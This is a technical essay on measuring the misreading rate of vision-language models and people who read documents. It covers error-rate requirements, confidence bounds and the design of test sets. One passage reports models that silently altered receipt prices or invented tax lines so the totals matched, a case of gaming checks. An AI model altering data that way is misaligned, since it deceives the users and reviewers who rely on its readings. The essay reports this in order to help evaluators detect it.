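| Finding and extracting data from medical records | 6.57% | 0.7% to 27.8% |

The human error rate that a VLM should be compared with depends on the task. Typists copying a number from a labelled box get about 0.3% wrong. People extracting a diagnosis from a patient's notes have to find and interpret it, and they get about 7% wrong. A VLM with a 3% error rate would be less accurate than the typists but more accurate than the people searching the notes.

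The pooled figures are only a rough guide. Most of the studies reported their own error rate without a comparison group, and differences in how researchers count errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. Researchers who found embarrassing rates were also less likely to publish them, as Garza and colleagues acknowledge.

Human error rates can differ more than a hundredfold within one project. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports first-pass error rates at four sites that used the same system, ranging from 0.015% of entries in Gambissara to 2.12% in Dioro. An organisation that wants to know whether a VLM is more accurate than its own staff therefore has to test both on the same documents.

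*An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, an analysis of four drug trials, cites earlier research in which typing each value twice (double entry) removed far more errors than visual checking or reading aloud, even when the same person typed both versions. This is probably because someone who retypes a value has to read the source again, while someone who checks a displayed value can glance and agree. Most review screens for AI output have people check a displayed value.

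### Why a second reader helps less than expected

Double reading catches an error only if the two readers disagree. Suppose each is wrong on 1% of fields. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of fields.

They share the same wrong answer on at most that many, because two wrong readings may differ. In 100,000 fields, at most about 10 errors would slip through. But if the second reader repeats half of the first reader's errors, the shared rate is

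0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% of fields.

Now 500 errors go undetected, at least 50 times as many as before. Each reader's accuracy is unchanged, so testing the readers separately would not reveal the increase.

The data-entry figures suggest that this happens in practice. If two typists erred independently, each at the pooled single-entry rate of 0.29%, they would make the same mistake on fewer than one field in 100,000. The pooled error rate for double entry is 0.14%, which is about half the single-entry rate but far higher than independence would predict. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap, because the two rates come largely from different studies and the person who resolves disagreements can also err.

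Two readers can make the same error because the same things mislead them. A smudged 3 looks like an 8 to both, and both expect the usual dose of 100 mg. Showing the second reader the first one's answer adds another shared source of error. Beck and colleagues point out that reviewers who see the same suggestion may agree because of it, so their agreement can overstate the quality of the data. Two models can also make the same error, yet some systems treat their agreement as grounds for accepting a reading.

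Double entry can also make data look error-free when they aren't. The West African project recorded a final error rate of 0% after its supervisors had corrected the mismatches between the typists' entries. That means no known mismatches remained, but if both typists had made the same error, it would not have shown up as a mismatch.

The second reader should work without seeing the first answer, and preferably from a better image or another source, so that the two readings are more independent. For example, a pharmacist who reads the dose from the original prescription doesn't depend on a smudged label. To measure how often errors coincide, an evaluator has to test both readers on fields with known answers and count how many of one reader's errors the other repeats.

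### Documented harm

The best-documented harm from a misread image predates VLMs. In March 2009, an automatic plate reader in a San Francisco police car read a 3 on Denise Green's number plate as a 7, which matched the plate of a stolen grey truck. Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. San Francisco police had instructions to confirm such a match by eye before a stop, but neither the officers in the camera car nor the sergeant who stopped Green did so. The officers had only a blurred picture and radioed the match anyway, and the sergeant acted on their call without reading the whole plate. Police held Green at gunpoint and handcuffed her. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set out these facts in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) and allowed her lawsuit to proceed.

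The known incidents with VLMs are milder and come from users' own accounts. In the diary study, GPT-4o misread an aircraft seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. A respondent to Garg and colleagues' survey used a lotion after Be My AI named the wrong variety. The lotion left a white cast on their skin, which they didn't notice until someone pointed it out.

Other survey respondents described more dangerous errors without naming the tool, so a VLM may not have been involved. One app identified canned pears as peaches in a household where the husband was severely allergic to peaches. Another gave medicine names completely different from those on the packet. One respondent became suspicious and phoned the pharmacy because a prescription was taking far too long to finish.

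These people noticed the errors because they already had an allergy in mind, knew they had never taken the medicine, or found that their tablets lasted too long. A survey would miss a misreading without such a clue, so the small number of known incidents is a poor measure of how many there have been.

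## How should a reliability requirement be written?

A buyer who asks for "99% accuracy" leaves the supplier free to choose what to count. The figure could refer to characters, fields or whole documents, to sharp scans or phone photos, and to every document or only those the system did not reject. A requirement is testable if two evaluators working separately would count the same errors and reach the same verdict.

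### The parts of a requirement

The table sets out a requirement for an imaginary app that reads the dose on medicine labels aloud to blind users. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | One dose, meaning the number and its unit, on one label |
| Error classes | Critical: wrong number, wrong unit, or another drug's dose. Minor: different spacing or abbreviation |
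| Operating conditions | Printed English labels, photographed by blind users with their own phones |
| Maximum rate and confidence | Critical errors in at most 0.02% of released doses, shown by a 95% upper confidence bound |
| Minimum coverage | The app gives a dose for at least 90% of submitted labels |
| Subgroup limits | At most 0.05% for blurred photos and for curved bottles, each tested separately |
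| Fixed version | The named model, prompt, image processing and confidence threshold |
| After abstention | The app explains what is wrong with the photo, asks for another, then offers a call to a pharmacist |

A requirement should define the unit it counts, because a system can return two values for one field. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven systems on 750 synthetic cheques, each with a payee, an amount, a date and a bank. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 990 dates, of which 304 were right. The paper gives its recall on dates (normally the share of true dates that a system finds) as 0.99, but the right dates cover only 41% of the cheques. Both figures can be correct only if wrong dates were not counted as missed ones. A buyer can avoid this problem by counting a field as wrong if it contains any wrong or surplus value.

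An error's class depends on how the reading will be used. A wrong date may matter little in a search index but be critical if it sets a filing deadline. For cheques, the class can also depend on which digit is misread and whether the amount is read too high or too low. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) accounts for the position of a misread digit and notes that reading an amount too high could overdraw the cheque writer's account.

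Silent corrections should be a separate class of error because they can pass the usual checks. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) reports that models reading receipts sometimes changed an item's price or invented a tax line so that the items added up to the total. A program that checks the sum would catch many misread digits, but it would pass these receipts. Evaluators therefore have to compare each value with the image as well as with the other values.

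A test result may not hold under different operating conditions. Patel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on cheques that were all dated 2024, and it scored 0.983 out of 1 on similar cheques. On 400 Indian-style cheques from another source, it scored 0.593 and gave the same date, 06/05/2024, for every one. SmolVLM2-2.2B, a smaller model, scored lower than Qwen on the original cheques but higher on the new ones, at 0.788, so a buyer who chose between them using the first test would have picked the worse model for the new cheques.

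A maximum error rate needs a confidence level because a test covers only a sample. A system with no errors in 100 readings may still have an error rate of 1% or 2%. The figure to compare with the limit is therefore the upper confidence bound, which is the highest error rate compatible with the test result.

A minimum coverage requirement stops a supplier from meeting the error limit by refusing nearly everything. Unusable output should count against coverage, as refusals do. The smallest model that Patel and colleagues fine-tuned returned output that software could not parse for 30.7% of the cheques.

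Subgroup limits protect people whose images are harder to read. In Garg and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4.1 did far worse on blurred, rotated photos than on clear ones. A good average over mostly clear photos would hide this from a user whose photos are usually blurred.

The last part, what happens after abstention, affects the total error rate. If the system releases a share *C* of the items with selective risk *r*, and people read the rest with error rate *m*, the overall rate is

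*C* × *r* + (1 − *C*) × *m*.

If a system has 90% coverage and a selective risk of 0.02%, and people read the remaining labels with the pooled error rate for single data entry, 0.29%, the overall error rate is about 0.047%. That is more than twice the limit for the system, and people make over 60% of the errors. The true rate would probably be higher, because the labels that the system declines tend to be hard for people too.

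### From tolerated harm to a maximum rate

The 0.02% in the table comes from a short calculation. Let *N* be the number of readings released in a year and *p* the critical error rate. Let *d* be the share of errors that someone catches before acting on them, and *h* the chance that an uncaught error does harm. The expected number of harms a year is *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h*. Setting this equal to *H*, the number of harms a year that the organisation will tolerate, and solving for *p* gives

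*p* = *H* / (*N* × (1 − *d*) × *h*).

Suppose the app makes a million readings a year, people catch half of the errors, one uncaught error in a hundred does harm, and the limit is one harm a year. Then

*p* = 1 / (1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 1/5,000 = 0.02%.

At that rate the app makes 200 critical errors a year. People catch 100 of them, and one of the other 100 does harm.

These inputs are invented, and the answer moves a long way when they change:

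| Change to the example | Maximum error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| People catch no errors (*d* = 0) | 0.01% |
| People catch 90% of errors (*d* = 0.9) | 0.1% |
| One uncaught error in 1,000 does harm (*h* = 0.001) | 0.2% |
| One uncaught error in 10 does harm (*h* = 0.1) | 0.002% |
| No errors caught, and one in 10 does harm | 0.001% |
| 90% caught, and one in 1,000 does harm | 1% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of a thousand. An organisation that has measured neither *d* nor *h* can justify almost any limit, so the formula is most useful for showing what to measure. The organisation can estimate *d* by planting known errors in normal work and counting how many of them people catch. The chance of harm, *h*, is harder to estimate, because the errors that come to light are often the ones that did harm. Without good evidence, the cautious choice is the highest plausible value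 of *h*.

Some kinds of error are easier to catch than others. Beck and colleagues' reviewers, for instance, caught most wrong digits but missed most broken reporting rules. With several classes of error *k*, the condition becomes

Σₖ *p*ₖ × (1 − *d*ₖ) × *h*ₖ ≤ *H* / *N*.

A plausible fabricated dose, which few people would question, then uses up far more of the allowance than an absurd one.

The choice of *H* is a decision about acceptable risk, and engineers have no special authority to make it. *H* is a long-run average. If harms occur independently, a system exactly at the limit of one harm a year would cause two or more in about 26% of years. If *H* is fixed, an app that takes ten times as many readings must have a tenth of the error rate. An organisation that finds this unreasonable could instead fix the number of harms per million readings, but the number of people harmed would then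 grow with sales.

### How field errors compound

A limit per field can allow many faulty documents. If a form has ten fields, each wrong 0.5% of the time, and errors are independent, the share of forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

If each of a form's ten fields has a 0.5% error rate and errors are independent, about 4.9% of forms will contain at least one error. Keeping faulty forms to 0.5% would require an error rate of about 0.05% per field. Dependence between errors could raise the 4.9% to at most 5%, but could lower it much further. If errors always struck all ten fields together, only 0.5% of forms would be faulty.

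The cheque results show how errors across fields compound. Patel and colleagues gave each field an F1 score. For their best fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the four scores multiply to 89.0%, close to the 88.9% of cheques on which it got all four fields right. For GPT-5 the product is 65%, but it got all four fields right on only 41.7% of cheques, probably because F1, as the study calculated it, is lenient towards wrong or surplus values.

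Which system ranks higher can also depend on the unit being scored. GPT-5 had a higher overall F1 than GPT-4.1 (0.928 against 0.909), but GPT-4.1 got more whole cheques right, at 45.4%. A buyer should set the limit on the unit that triggers the action. For a payments department, that unit is the payment, which goes wrong if the payee, the account number or the amount is wrong, regardless of whether the rest of the invoice is read correctly.

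### Lonkar's framework

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, cited earlier for its four outcomes of human review, proposes the most complete template for such a requirement. The paper, by independent researcher Subodh Lonkar, contains definitions, short proofs and invented examples but no data, and Lonkar states that nobody has yet validated the framework empirically.

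A reliability requirement should be written in terms of typed facts. A typed fact is a value together with everything that fixes its meaning: whose it is, what it measures, its unit, period and sign, and the region of the image that supports it. All the parts that apply must be right. The system stores the text as printed separately from the cleaned-up value, so a reviewer can see whether it misread the text or misinterpreted it. If nothing on the page supports a value, the system should mark it as absent, illegible or inferred, and a correct guess does not count as a successful reading.

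Lonkar's example is a bank statement with a payroll payment of −480,000. If a system drops the minus sign, that one-character mistake records the payment as a deposit. The running balance no longer adds up, so the software holds the entry back and sends it to a person along with the relevant part of the image.

The framework sorts fields into five classes, from C0 (cosmetic) to C4 (critical for safety, compliance or the law). It then sets gates, which are separate limits on particular kinds of critical error. A system qualifies for automatic use only if

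*S* ≥ τ, and *U*₉ ≤ η₉ for every gate *g*,

where *S* is the overall score, τ its minimum, *U*₉ the upper confidence bound on the error rate at gate *g*, and η₉ the limit for that gate.

The gates are there because a high average can hide complete failure on one part. Suppose account numbers make up 10% of an overall score. One system reads every account number wrongly and everything else perfectly, and scores 90%. Another gets 85% on every part, including account numbers. The first system scores higher, even though it would misdirect every payment. Lonkar proves that such a pair exists for any weighted average in which every part has some weight.

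Lonkar also notes that several separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence that all of them hold, and suggests a stricter level for each gate where joint confidence is needed. The decision to accept a system doesn't need that correction, because a system that breaks one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that gate, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all. However, adding gates makes a good system more likely to fail one by chance.

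Review follows from expected loss. Let *q* be the probability that a reading is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the chance that the field is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the reading costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper when

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

If a review costs £0.50 and leaves a 1% chance of error, a field whose misreading would cost £500 should go to a person whenever *q*, the probability that the model read it correctly, is below 98.9%. If the misreading would cost £5, the threshold is 89%. A single confidence threshold for the whole document would send too many fields with low error costs to review, or too few with high error costs.

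The rule depends on two quantities that are hard to estimate. It requires a calibrated *q*, but the confidence signals tested so far are weak. It also treats *r* as a constant, although the error left after review depends on how likely the reading was to be right before review. When nearly all readings are already right, reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct, so review can do harm even if it costs nothing.

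Lonkar also requires a new qualification test after any change to the model, prompt, image processing, validation rules or threshold. This is rightly stricter than naming a model version, because the "do not correct" prompt that Lee and colleagues tried more than doubled one model's error rate on clean pages. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system does not qualify, and nobody may relax the limits after seeing the test errors.

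### Bank cheques in the 1990s

Cheque readers had to meet a two-part requirement long before VLMs. Banks employed people to type in the amounts, and a machine became worth buying once it could read 50% of cheques with less than 1% error and pass the rest to clerks. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio's *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* describes a system that read 50% of a mix of business and personal cheques correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%. A bank put it into service in June 1996.

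That 1% error rate is a share of all the cheques. The system released readings for 51 cheques in every 100 and got one of them wrong, so its selective risk, the error rate among released readings, was about 2%. A contract that specified only "1% error" would leave unclear whether the limit applied to all cheques or only to those with released readings, and the second rate is about twice the first.

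Later systems improved mainly by reading a larger share of cheques. Anisimov, Augustin and colleagues (1999) described readers from the French company A2iA that accepted 60–75% of cheques in production, with a misread rate close to 1%, which they equated with a human operator's. *Industrial bank check processing* (Gorski, Anisimov and Augustin, 2001) gave a range of 65–85% at the same misread rate. Raising coverage while holding the error rate constant is a sound way to manage a reading system, provided the error rate was acceptable to begin with.

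The threshold for cheques came from the economics of typing. By 2001 A2iA's product was processing over 10 million documents a day, so a 1% misread rate meant at least 65,000 wrong amounts daily before any later check. Whether that was tolerable depends on how many of them the banks caught and how the rest affected customers (*d* and *h* in the harm formula), neither of which an economic threshold takes into account.

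### Home glucose meters

People with diabetes use home glucose meters to decide what to eat and how much insulin to take, so the international standard for these meters, ISO 15197, has to address harm directly. Its 2013 revision narrowed the permitted error from ±20% to ±15% and introduced formal criteria for tests by patients, according to *More accurate self-testing results for diabetes patients with new ISO standard* (Lazarte, 2013). At least 95% of results must now be within 15% of a reference measurement, or within 15 mg/dl when glucose is below 100 mg/dl. At least 99% must fall in the two lowest-risk zones of an error grid.

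An error grid is a chart that plots a glucose meter's readings against the true glucose levels. Experts divide it into zones according to what a patient would do on seeing each reading. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* lists the zones of the Parkes grid, which regulators use. Errors in zone B have little or no effect on the outcome, errors in zone C are likely to affect it, errors in zone D could carry significant risk, and errors in zone E could have dangerous consequences.

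The same numerical error can therefore matter much more at one blood sugar level than at another. If the true level is 60 mg/dl and the meter shows 110, the error hides a low that needs sugar at once. Showing 350 when the true level is 300 matters less, because the patient sees a high reading either way.

The zones also depend on the patient. The Parkes grid has separate versions for type 1 and type 2 diabetes because people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors, as *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* explains. Nobody has drawn a grid specifically for newborns, so the existing grids may set the wrong accuracy standard for them.

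A pharmacist could draw such a grid for the doses of a particular drug, and an engineer could draw one for a pressure gauge, around the pressure at which a valve must open. The method doesn't suit account numbers, because one wrong digit is as bad as five.

The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, takes a different approach in its 2020 guidance for home meters. It recommends that 95% of results be within 15% of the reference and 99% within 20%, across the whole range that the manufacturer claims. Several of its recommendations on testing would carry over to a reading app:

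- At least 350 lay people test themselves, with only the draft instructions to help them.
- The test strips come from at least three manufacturing lots and have gone through normal shipping.
- The manufacturer submits every result, including error codes and outliers.
- For each result more than 20% off, the manufacturer explains why such errors would not endanger users "when billions of tests are performed".

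The last item deals with a weakness of any percentage limit. One per cent of a billion tests is 10 million, and the 99% criterion does not limit how wrong those results may be.

The guidance also has equivalents of abstention and minimum coverage. A manufacturer whose meter is unreliable at very low glucose levels should narrow the range it claims, and the meter should show an error code for readings outside that range. But the claimed range should still cover at least 50 to 400 mg/dl unless the manufacturer can justify a different range on clinical grounds.

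The FDA applies its percentages to the results in the study, without an upper confidence bound. With 350 results, up to three may be more than 20% off. A meter with errors that large on 2% of tests, twice the intended limit, would still meet this criterion about 8% of the time. Klonoff, Parkes and Kovatchev's protocol for testing meters set the number of accurate readings needed to pass according to the number of trials, instead of using a fixed percentage.

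The ISO limits were based on what meters could achieve as well as on harm. According to the standard's introduction, reproduced in CEN's *In vitro diagnostic test systems* (2015), its drafters had to weigh desirable goals against the capabilities of existing meters, and better technology made the 2013 limits possible. Taking current capabilities into account worked because meters were already good enough to be useful. It would be a poor way to set a limit for reading clocks, where the best score on ClockBench in March 2026 was about 51%.

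### No worse than a person, or an absolute limit?

A relative standard, such as A2iA's comparison with a human operator, requires the system to do at least as well as the people who do the job now. An absolute standard sets a limit that does not depend on who else could do the job, and the harm formula gives such a limit.

The relative standard is easier to apply because nobody has to estimate *h*. It also avoids rejecting a system that makes fewer errors than the typists it would replace. For example, if the system misreads 0.1% of fields and the typists misread 0.29%, an absolute limit of 0.02% would rule out the system and leave the typists in place, resulting in almost three times as many errors.

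Human performance can also determine the operating conditions that a requirement covers. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the principle that a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either. They showed altered pictures of cars to about 2,000 people and measured how much frost, blur, noise and other distortion people could tolerate in each task before their performance suffered. On their scale of visible change, which runs from 0 to 1, people tolerated frost up to 0.84. The requirement is then that the system be at least as accurate on pictures with up to that much frost as on the originals.

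An evaluator could do the same with blurred labels, which would settle what "a readable photo" means. But the requirement only compares a system's error rate on blurred labels with its error rate on sharp ones. A system that misread 5% of both would pass, so the requirement also needs a limit on the error rate.

"No worse than a person" also doesn't specify which person. Data-entry error rates differed more than a hundredfold between sites in the West African project, and a supplier would prefer to be compared with the worst site. For a blind person alone at home, the alternative to the model may be a sighted helper, a phone call or no reading at all.

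Equal error rates may not mean equal harm either. Suppose colleagues catch 80% of a typist's errors, because many look odd, but only 30% of a model's, because they look plausible. The model's error rate would then have to be about 3.5 times lower for the same number of errors to go uncaught. A fair comparison uses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h* for both, with all three values measured on the same documents. A model can also repeat one mistake across every customer's documents, as with the 400 identical dates, while a typist's bad habits affect only that typist's work.

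Absolute limits are only as good as the estimates behind them. The FDA leaves room for judgement and may clear a meter that misses the agency's accuracy criteria if its other features bring compensating benefits.

Whether to judge a system against people or against a fixed limit depends largely on what happens if the system is rejected. If people would keep doing the reading and would do more harm than the system, comparing the two is the right way to choose between them. But the comparison can't show that either is safe enough, so an organisation should also set a maximum error rate based on the harm it will tolerate, and test both its staff and the system against it. If both fail, it needs to change the task, for instance by having the pharmacy print the dose in a machine-readable code. If it can't do that, it should use whichever reader does less harm and record how far that reader exceeds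 the limit.

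## How large a test shows that a misreading rate is low enough?

The medicine-label app in the example requirement may misread at most 0.02% of the doses it releases, or one in 5,000. A test on 100 labels would provide very little evidence, since an app with ten times the permitted error rate would still read all 100 correctly about 82% of the time. To show that the app meets the limit, an evaluator needs about 15,000 readings without a critical error, and more if several readings come from the same page, phone or person.

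### The upper confidence bound

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* readings at random from real use and finds that *k* of them are wrong. If errors are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding *k* or fewer errors is

P(*X* ≤ *k*) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* readings out of *n*. The chance shrinks as *p* grows, and the 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%. With any higher error rate, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. Clopper and Pearson published this exact bound in 1934, and it carries their names.

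If the test finds no errors, only the first term of the sum remains, and the bound *U* solves

(1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *U*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *U*, ln(1 − *U*) is close to −*U*, so

*U* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a test of n readings finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. A limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 error-free readings, and a limit of 0.02% takes about 15,000. Only released readings count towards the total, so an app that releases 90% of its readings would need about 16,700 labels for the 0.02% limit.

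The bound can also be calculated when a test finds errors. Strom and colleagues' blood-pressure reader misread 7 of 414 photographs, or 1.7%, but the upper bound on its misreading rate is about 3.2%. A buyer with a limit of 3% could not accept the reader on that evidence.

A test that allows no errors is the shortest, but it also fails many good systems. These are the options for a limit of 0.02%:

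| Critical errors allowed | Readings needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.004% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 75% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 46% | 93% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 77% | over 99% |

An app with half the permitted error rate would fail the shortest test more than three times out of four. Suppliers therefore have a reason to pay for a longer test or to build a system with an error rate far below the limit.

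The evaluator has to choose a row before testing starts. If someone plans 15,000 readings but switches to the second row and continues to 23,700 whenever the first 15,000 contain one error, a system exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### False certification

A system that misreads too often can easily get through a short test without an error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls the chance of this the false-certification probability. The paper is about testing AI models for harmful output, but the arithmetic applies to any rare error. If a system errs at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials produce no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

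One of the test suites that Kaur examined has 313 prompts. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, it would find no failures 73.1% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes more than 2,995 trials. The same formula gives these figures for a reading system:

| Readings in the test | Chance of no errors at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of no errors at a true rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 73% | 94% |
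| 1,000 | 37% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 55% |
| 15,000 | under 0.001% | 5% |

Short tests also make it hard to distinguish one low rate from another. The chance of seeing no misreadings in 520 trials is 59% if the true rate is 0.1% and 77% if it is 0.05%, so a result with no misreadings is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

Comparing two systems takes more readings than checking one against a limit. By Kaur's calculation, requiring 299 trials without a misreading keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a system with a 1% misreading rate below 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a second system has half that rate takes about 3,679 trials per system. Running both systems on the same images usually reduces the number of trials needed, because a hard image then affects both.

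### Fields from the same page

All these figures assume independent readings. Ten fields from one page are not independent, because the same blur or unusual layout can spoil several of them. The design effect measures how much information this costs. If each page supplies *m* fields, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same page, then

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The correlation is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all the fields on a page are right or wrong together. With ten fields per page and a correlation of about 0.11, the design effect is 2, so the test needs 30,000 readings instead of 15,000. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports design effects of 1.84 to 2.45 for real documents. If all ten fields always failed together, the evaluator would need 150,000 readings, from 15,000 pages.

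Kaur notes that this formula is an approximation based on variance. Evaluators should not put the effective sample size it gives into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a count of real, independent trials. Kaur recommends also reporting a bound from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial, in which the error rate varies from page to page. For the ten-field pages above, that model requires about 22,000 error-free readings, so doubling the sample is the more cautious choice. Evaluators can avoid the problem by drawing one field at random from each page.

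Photographs can be clustered too. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* tested the new version of its reader on 49 photographs, and the reader never suggested a medicine that wasn't on the prescription. If the photographs were independent, the upper bound on such errors would be 5.9% of photographs. But they show only 15 documents, and if repeated photographs of a document add no information, the bound is 18%. The study's confidence intervals correctly account for this by resampling documents instead of photographs. However, all nine handwritten documents came from one writer, so no statistical adjustment can show how the reader would perform on other people's handwriting.

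### Reading the same image again

A model can give different readings of the same image. Evaluators often try to prevent this by setting the model's sampling temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable next token. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) sent a model three identical requests at this setting for each of 24 diagrams. The three replies never had identical wording, and they agreed on the diagram's content for only 11 of the 24.

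*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) explains why the same input can produce different outputs. Processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and a cloud service may send the same request to different hardware. One changed token early in a reply can change everything after it. Software on fixed hardware can avoid this. The prescription reader gave identical output when rerun on the same input, and in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), three open models gave stable results at temperature 0 while GPT-4o's varied slightly.

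The variation affects decisions as well as wording:

- On *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of images from the life sciences, the best models got about 40% of tasks right in at least one of three runs, but no model got 17% right in all three.
- In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 assessed a text document five times in one day. Two runs reached opposite conclusions, and the other three answered that they couldn't determine the result.
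- Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether small text models refuse harmful requests. Even at temperature 0, the decision changed between runs for 5% to 12% of requests, although some of these changes came from the model that classified the replies.

A test that reads each image once is still valid. If users also get one reading per image, the test measures the error rate they will experience, including the random part. But repeated readings are a poor substitute for more images. If the model always repeats its mistakes, five readings of each of 3,000 images provide no more information than one reading of each.

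Published intervals can obscure this distinction. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of visual search, repeated its evaluation three times on the same 300 questions. Its intervals describe the variation between runs, and the paper states that they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Kaur gives an example of mixed units from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, but the share of responses that were harmful can't be calculated from these numbers.

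Repeated runs are still useful for diagnosis, since they separate random errors from stable ones. They also help when comparing two prompts or models. *Seeing vs. Counting* found that results drifted between days, so an evaluator should run both versions in the same session. But evaluators must not use consistency as a measure of accuracy, since even the least accurate model in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* was highly consistent.

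### Building the test set

The images should be a random sample of what users submit, including failed uploads and bad photographs. Even a large test with no errors can't establish an upper limit on the error rate in use if its images come from elsewhere. A random sample contains few examples of rare conditions, so conditions such as blur, glare, handwriting and rare formats need to be sampled separately, as strata. In *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026), reviewers passed the OCR output for 95% of clean chat screenshots, 60% of label and receipt photos, and 45% of handwritten or blurry images.

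The example requirement limits critical errors on blurred photos to 0.05%, and showing that a model meets it takes about 6,000 error-free readings. If 10% of users' photos are blurred, a random sample of 15,000 contains only 1,500 blurred photos, so the evaluator has to collect another 4,500. The evaluator must exclude these extra photos from the overall error rate or give them less weight, because otherwise blurred photos would be overrepresented in it. A format that makes up 0.5% of use would supply only 75 images in the random sample, and reading all 75 correctly would show only that the error rate for that format is below about 4%.

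Public benchmarks are seldom large enough to show that a misreading rate is acceptably low. Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, assembled 453 images in 29 languages to help archives choose a model, typically taking ten from each source. Ten images can be enough to identify a very poor model. On the Chinese handwriting, Gemini 3 Pro had a character error rate of 5%, while a small Mistral model had one of 904%. But if a model read all ten perfectly, its true rate of faulty pages could still be as high as 26%. Boillet and colleagues advise choosing a model on data that match the target documents.

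The answer key should come from double entry by people who can't see the system's output. Even this may not be accurate enough for a limit of 0.02%. At the pooled error rate of 0.14% from the medical studies, the answer key for 15,000 doses would contain about 21 mistakes, and a perfect system would appear to fail.

*Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (Levchenko, 2025) shows how to measure errors in an answer key. One expert corrected a machine's draft transcription of 1,029 pages from 18th-century Russian books, and a second person checked a sample of 500 lines. The two versions matched on 99.93% of characters but only 98.6% of lines. This agreement is high enough to compare models with error rates of 3% to 16%, but not to certify a rate of 0.02%. Starting from a machine's draft also risks leaving its plausible mistakes in the key.

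Evaluators can check the image again wherever the system and the answer key disagree, as the DAISY testers did. This removes false alarms, but it can't find a mistake that the system and the key share. It is better to use a key that doesn't depend on reading the photograph. For medicine labels, this could be the pharmacy's dispensing record, checked against the packet. Lee and colleagues generated their pages from known text, so they knew the correct answers, although such pages are cleaner than real ones.

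**Illegible fields.** A dispensing record gives the dose even if nobody could read it in the photo. The people who label the test set should therefore also look at the photo alone and mark the dose as legible, illegible or absent. If the dose is illegible or absent, any released reading counts as an error, even if it matches the record. Labelers will disagree about some photos, and in the study with the chat screenshots, reviewers agreed least on handwritten and blurry images. The evaluator needs a rule for disagreements before the test begins, because leaving those photos out would remove many of the hardest images.

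A model that saw the test pages in training may reproduce the text from memory, a problem called leakage. Levchenko used scans from a restricted library collection that nobody had transcribed or published, and kept them offline during all known training periods. METATR's images come from existing test sets, most of them public, so developers may have trained on them. Leakage can also happen through tuning. The prescription reader rejects photographs below a confidence threshold, and its developer set that threshold using earlier photographs of the 15 test documents. A fair test needs documents that were not used to choose the model, the prompt or the threshold.

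### Different users, different error rates

Even a well-sampled test gives only the average misreading rate across all users. In November 2026, Zhao argued in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a system's reliability depends on who is using it. The argument comes from software engineering, where an operational profile describes which tasks users bring and how often. The same program can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another whose tasks often trigger its faults.

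Zhao's example is GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions are 90% of the first kind would get right answers about 87% of the time, and someone with the opposite mix about 59% of the time. The mix matters for photographs too. In Garg and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 failed on 1.6% of product photos without a fault and on 25.1% of photos with one. A user would get a wrong or incomplete description about 4% of the time if 10% of their photos had faults, and about 16% of the time if 60% did.

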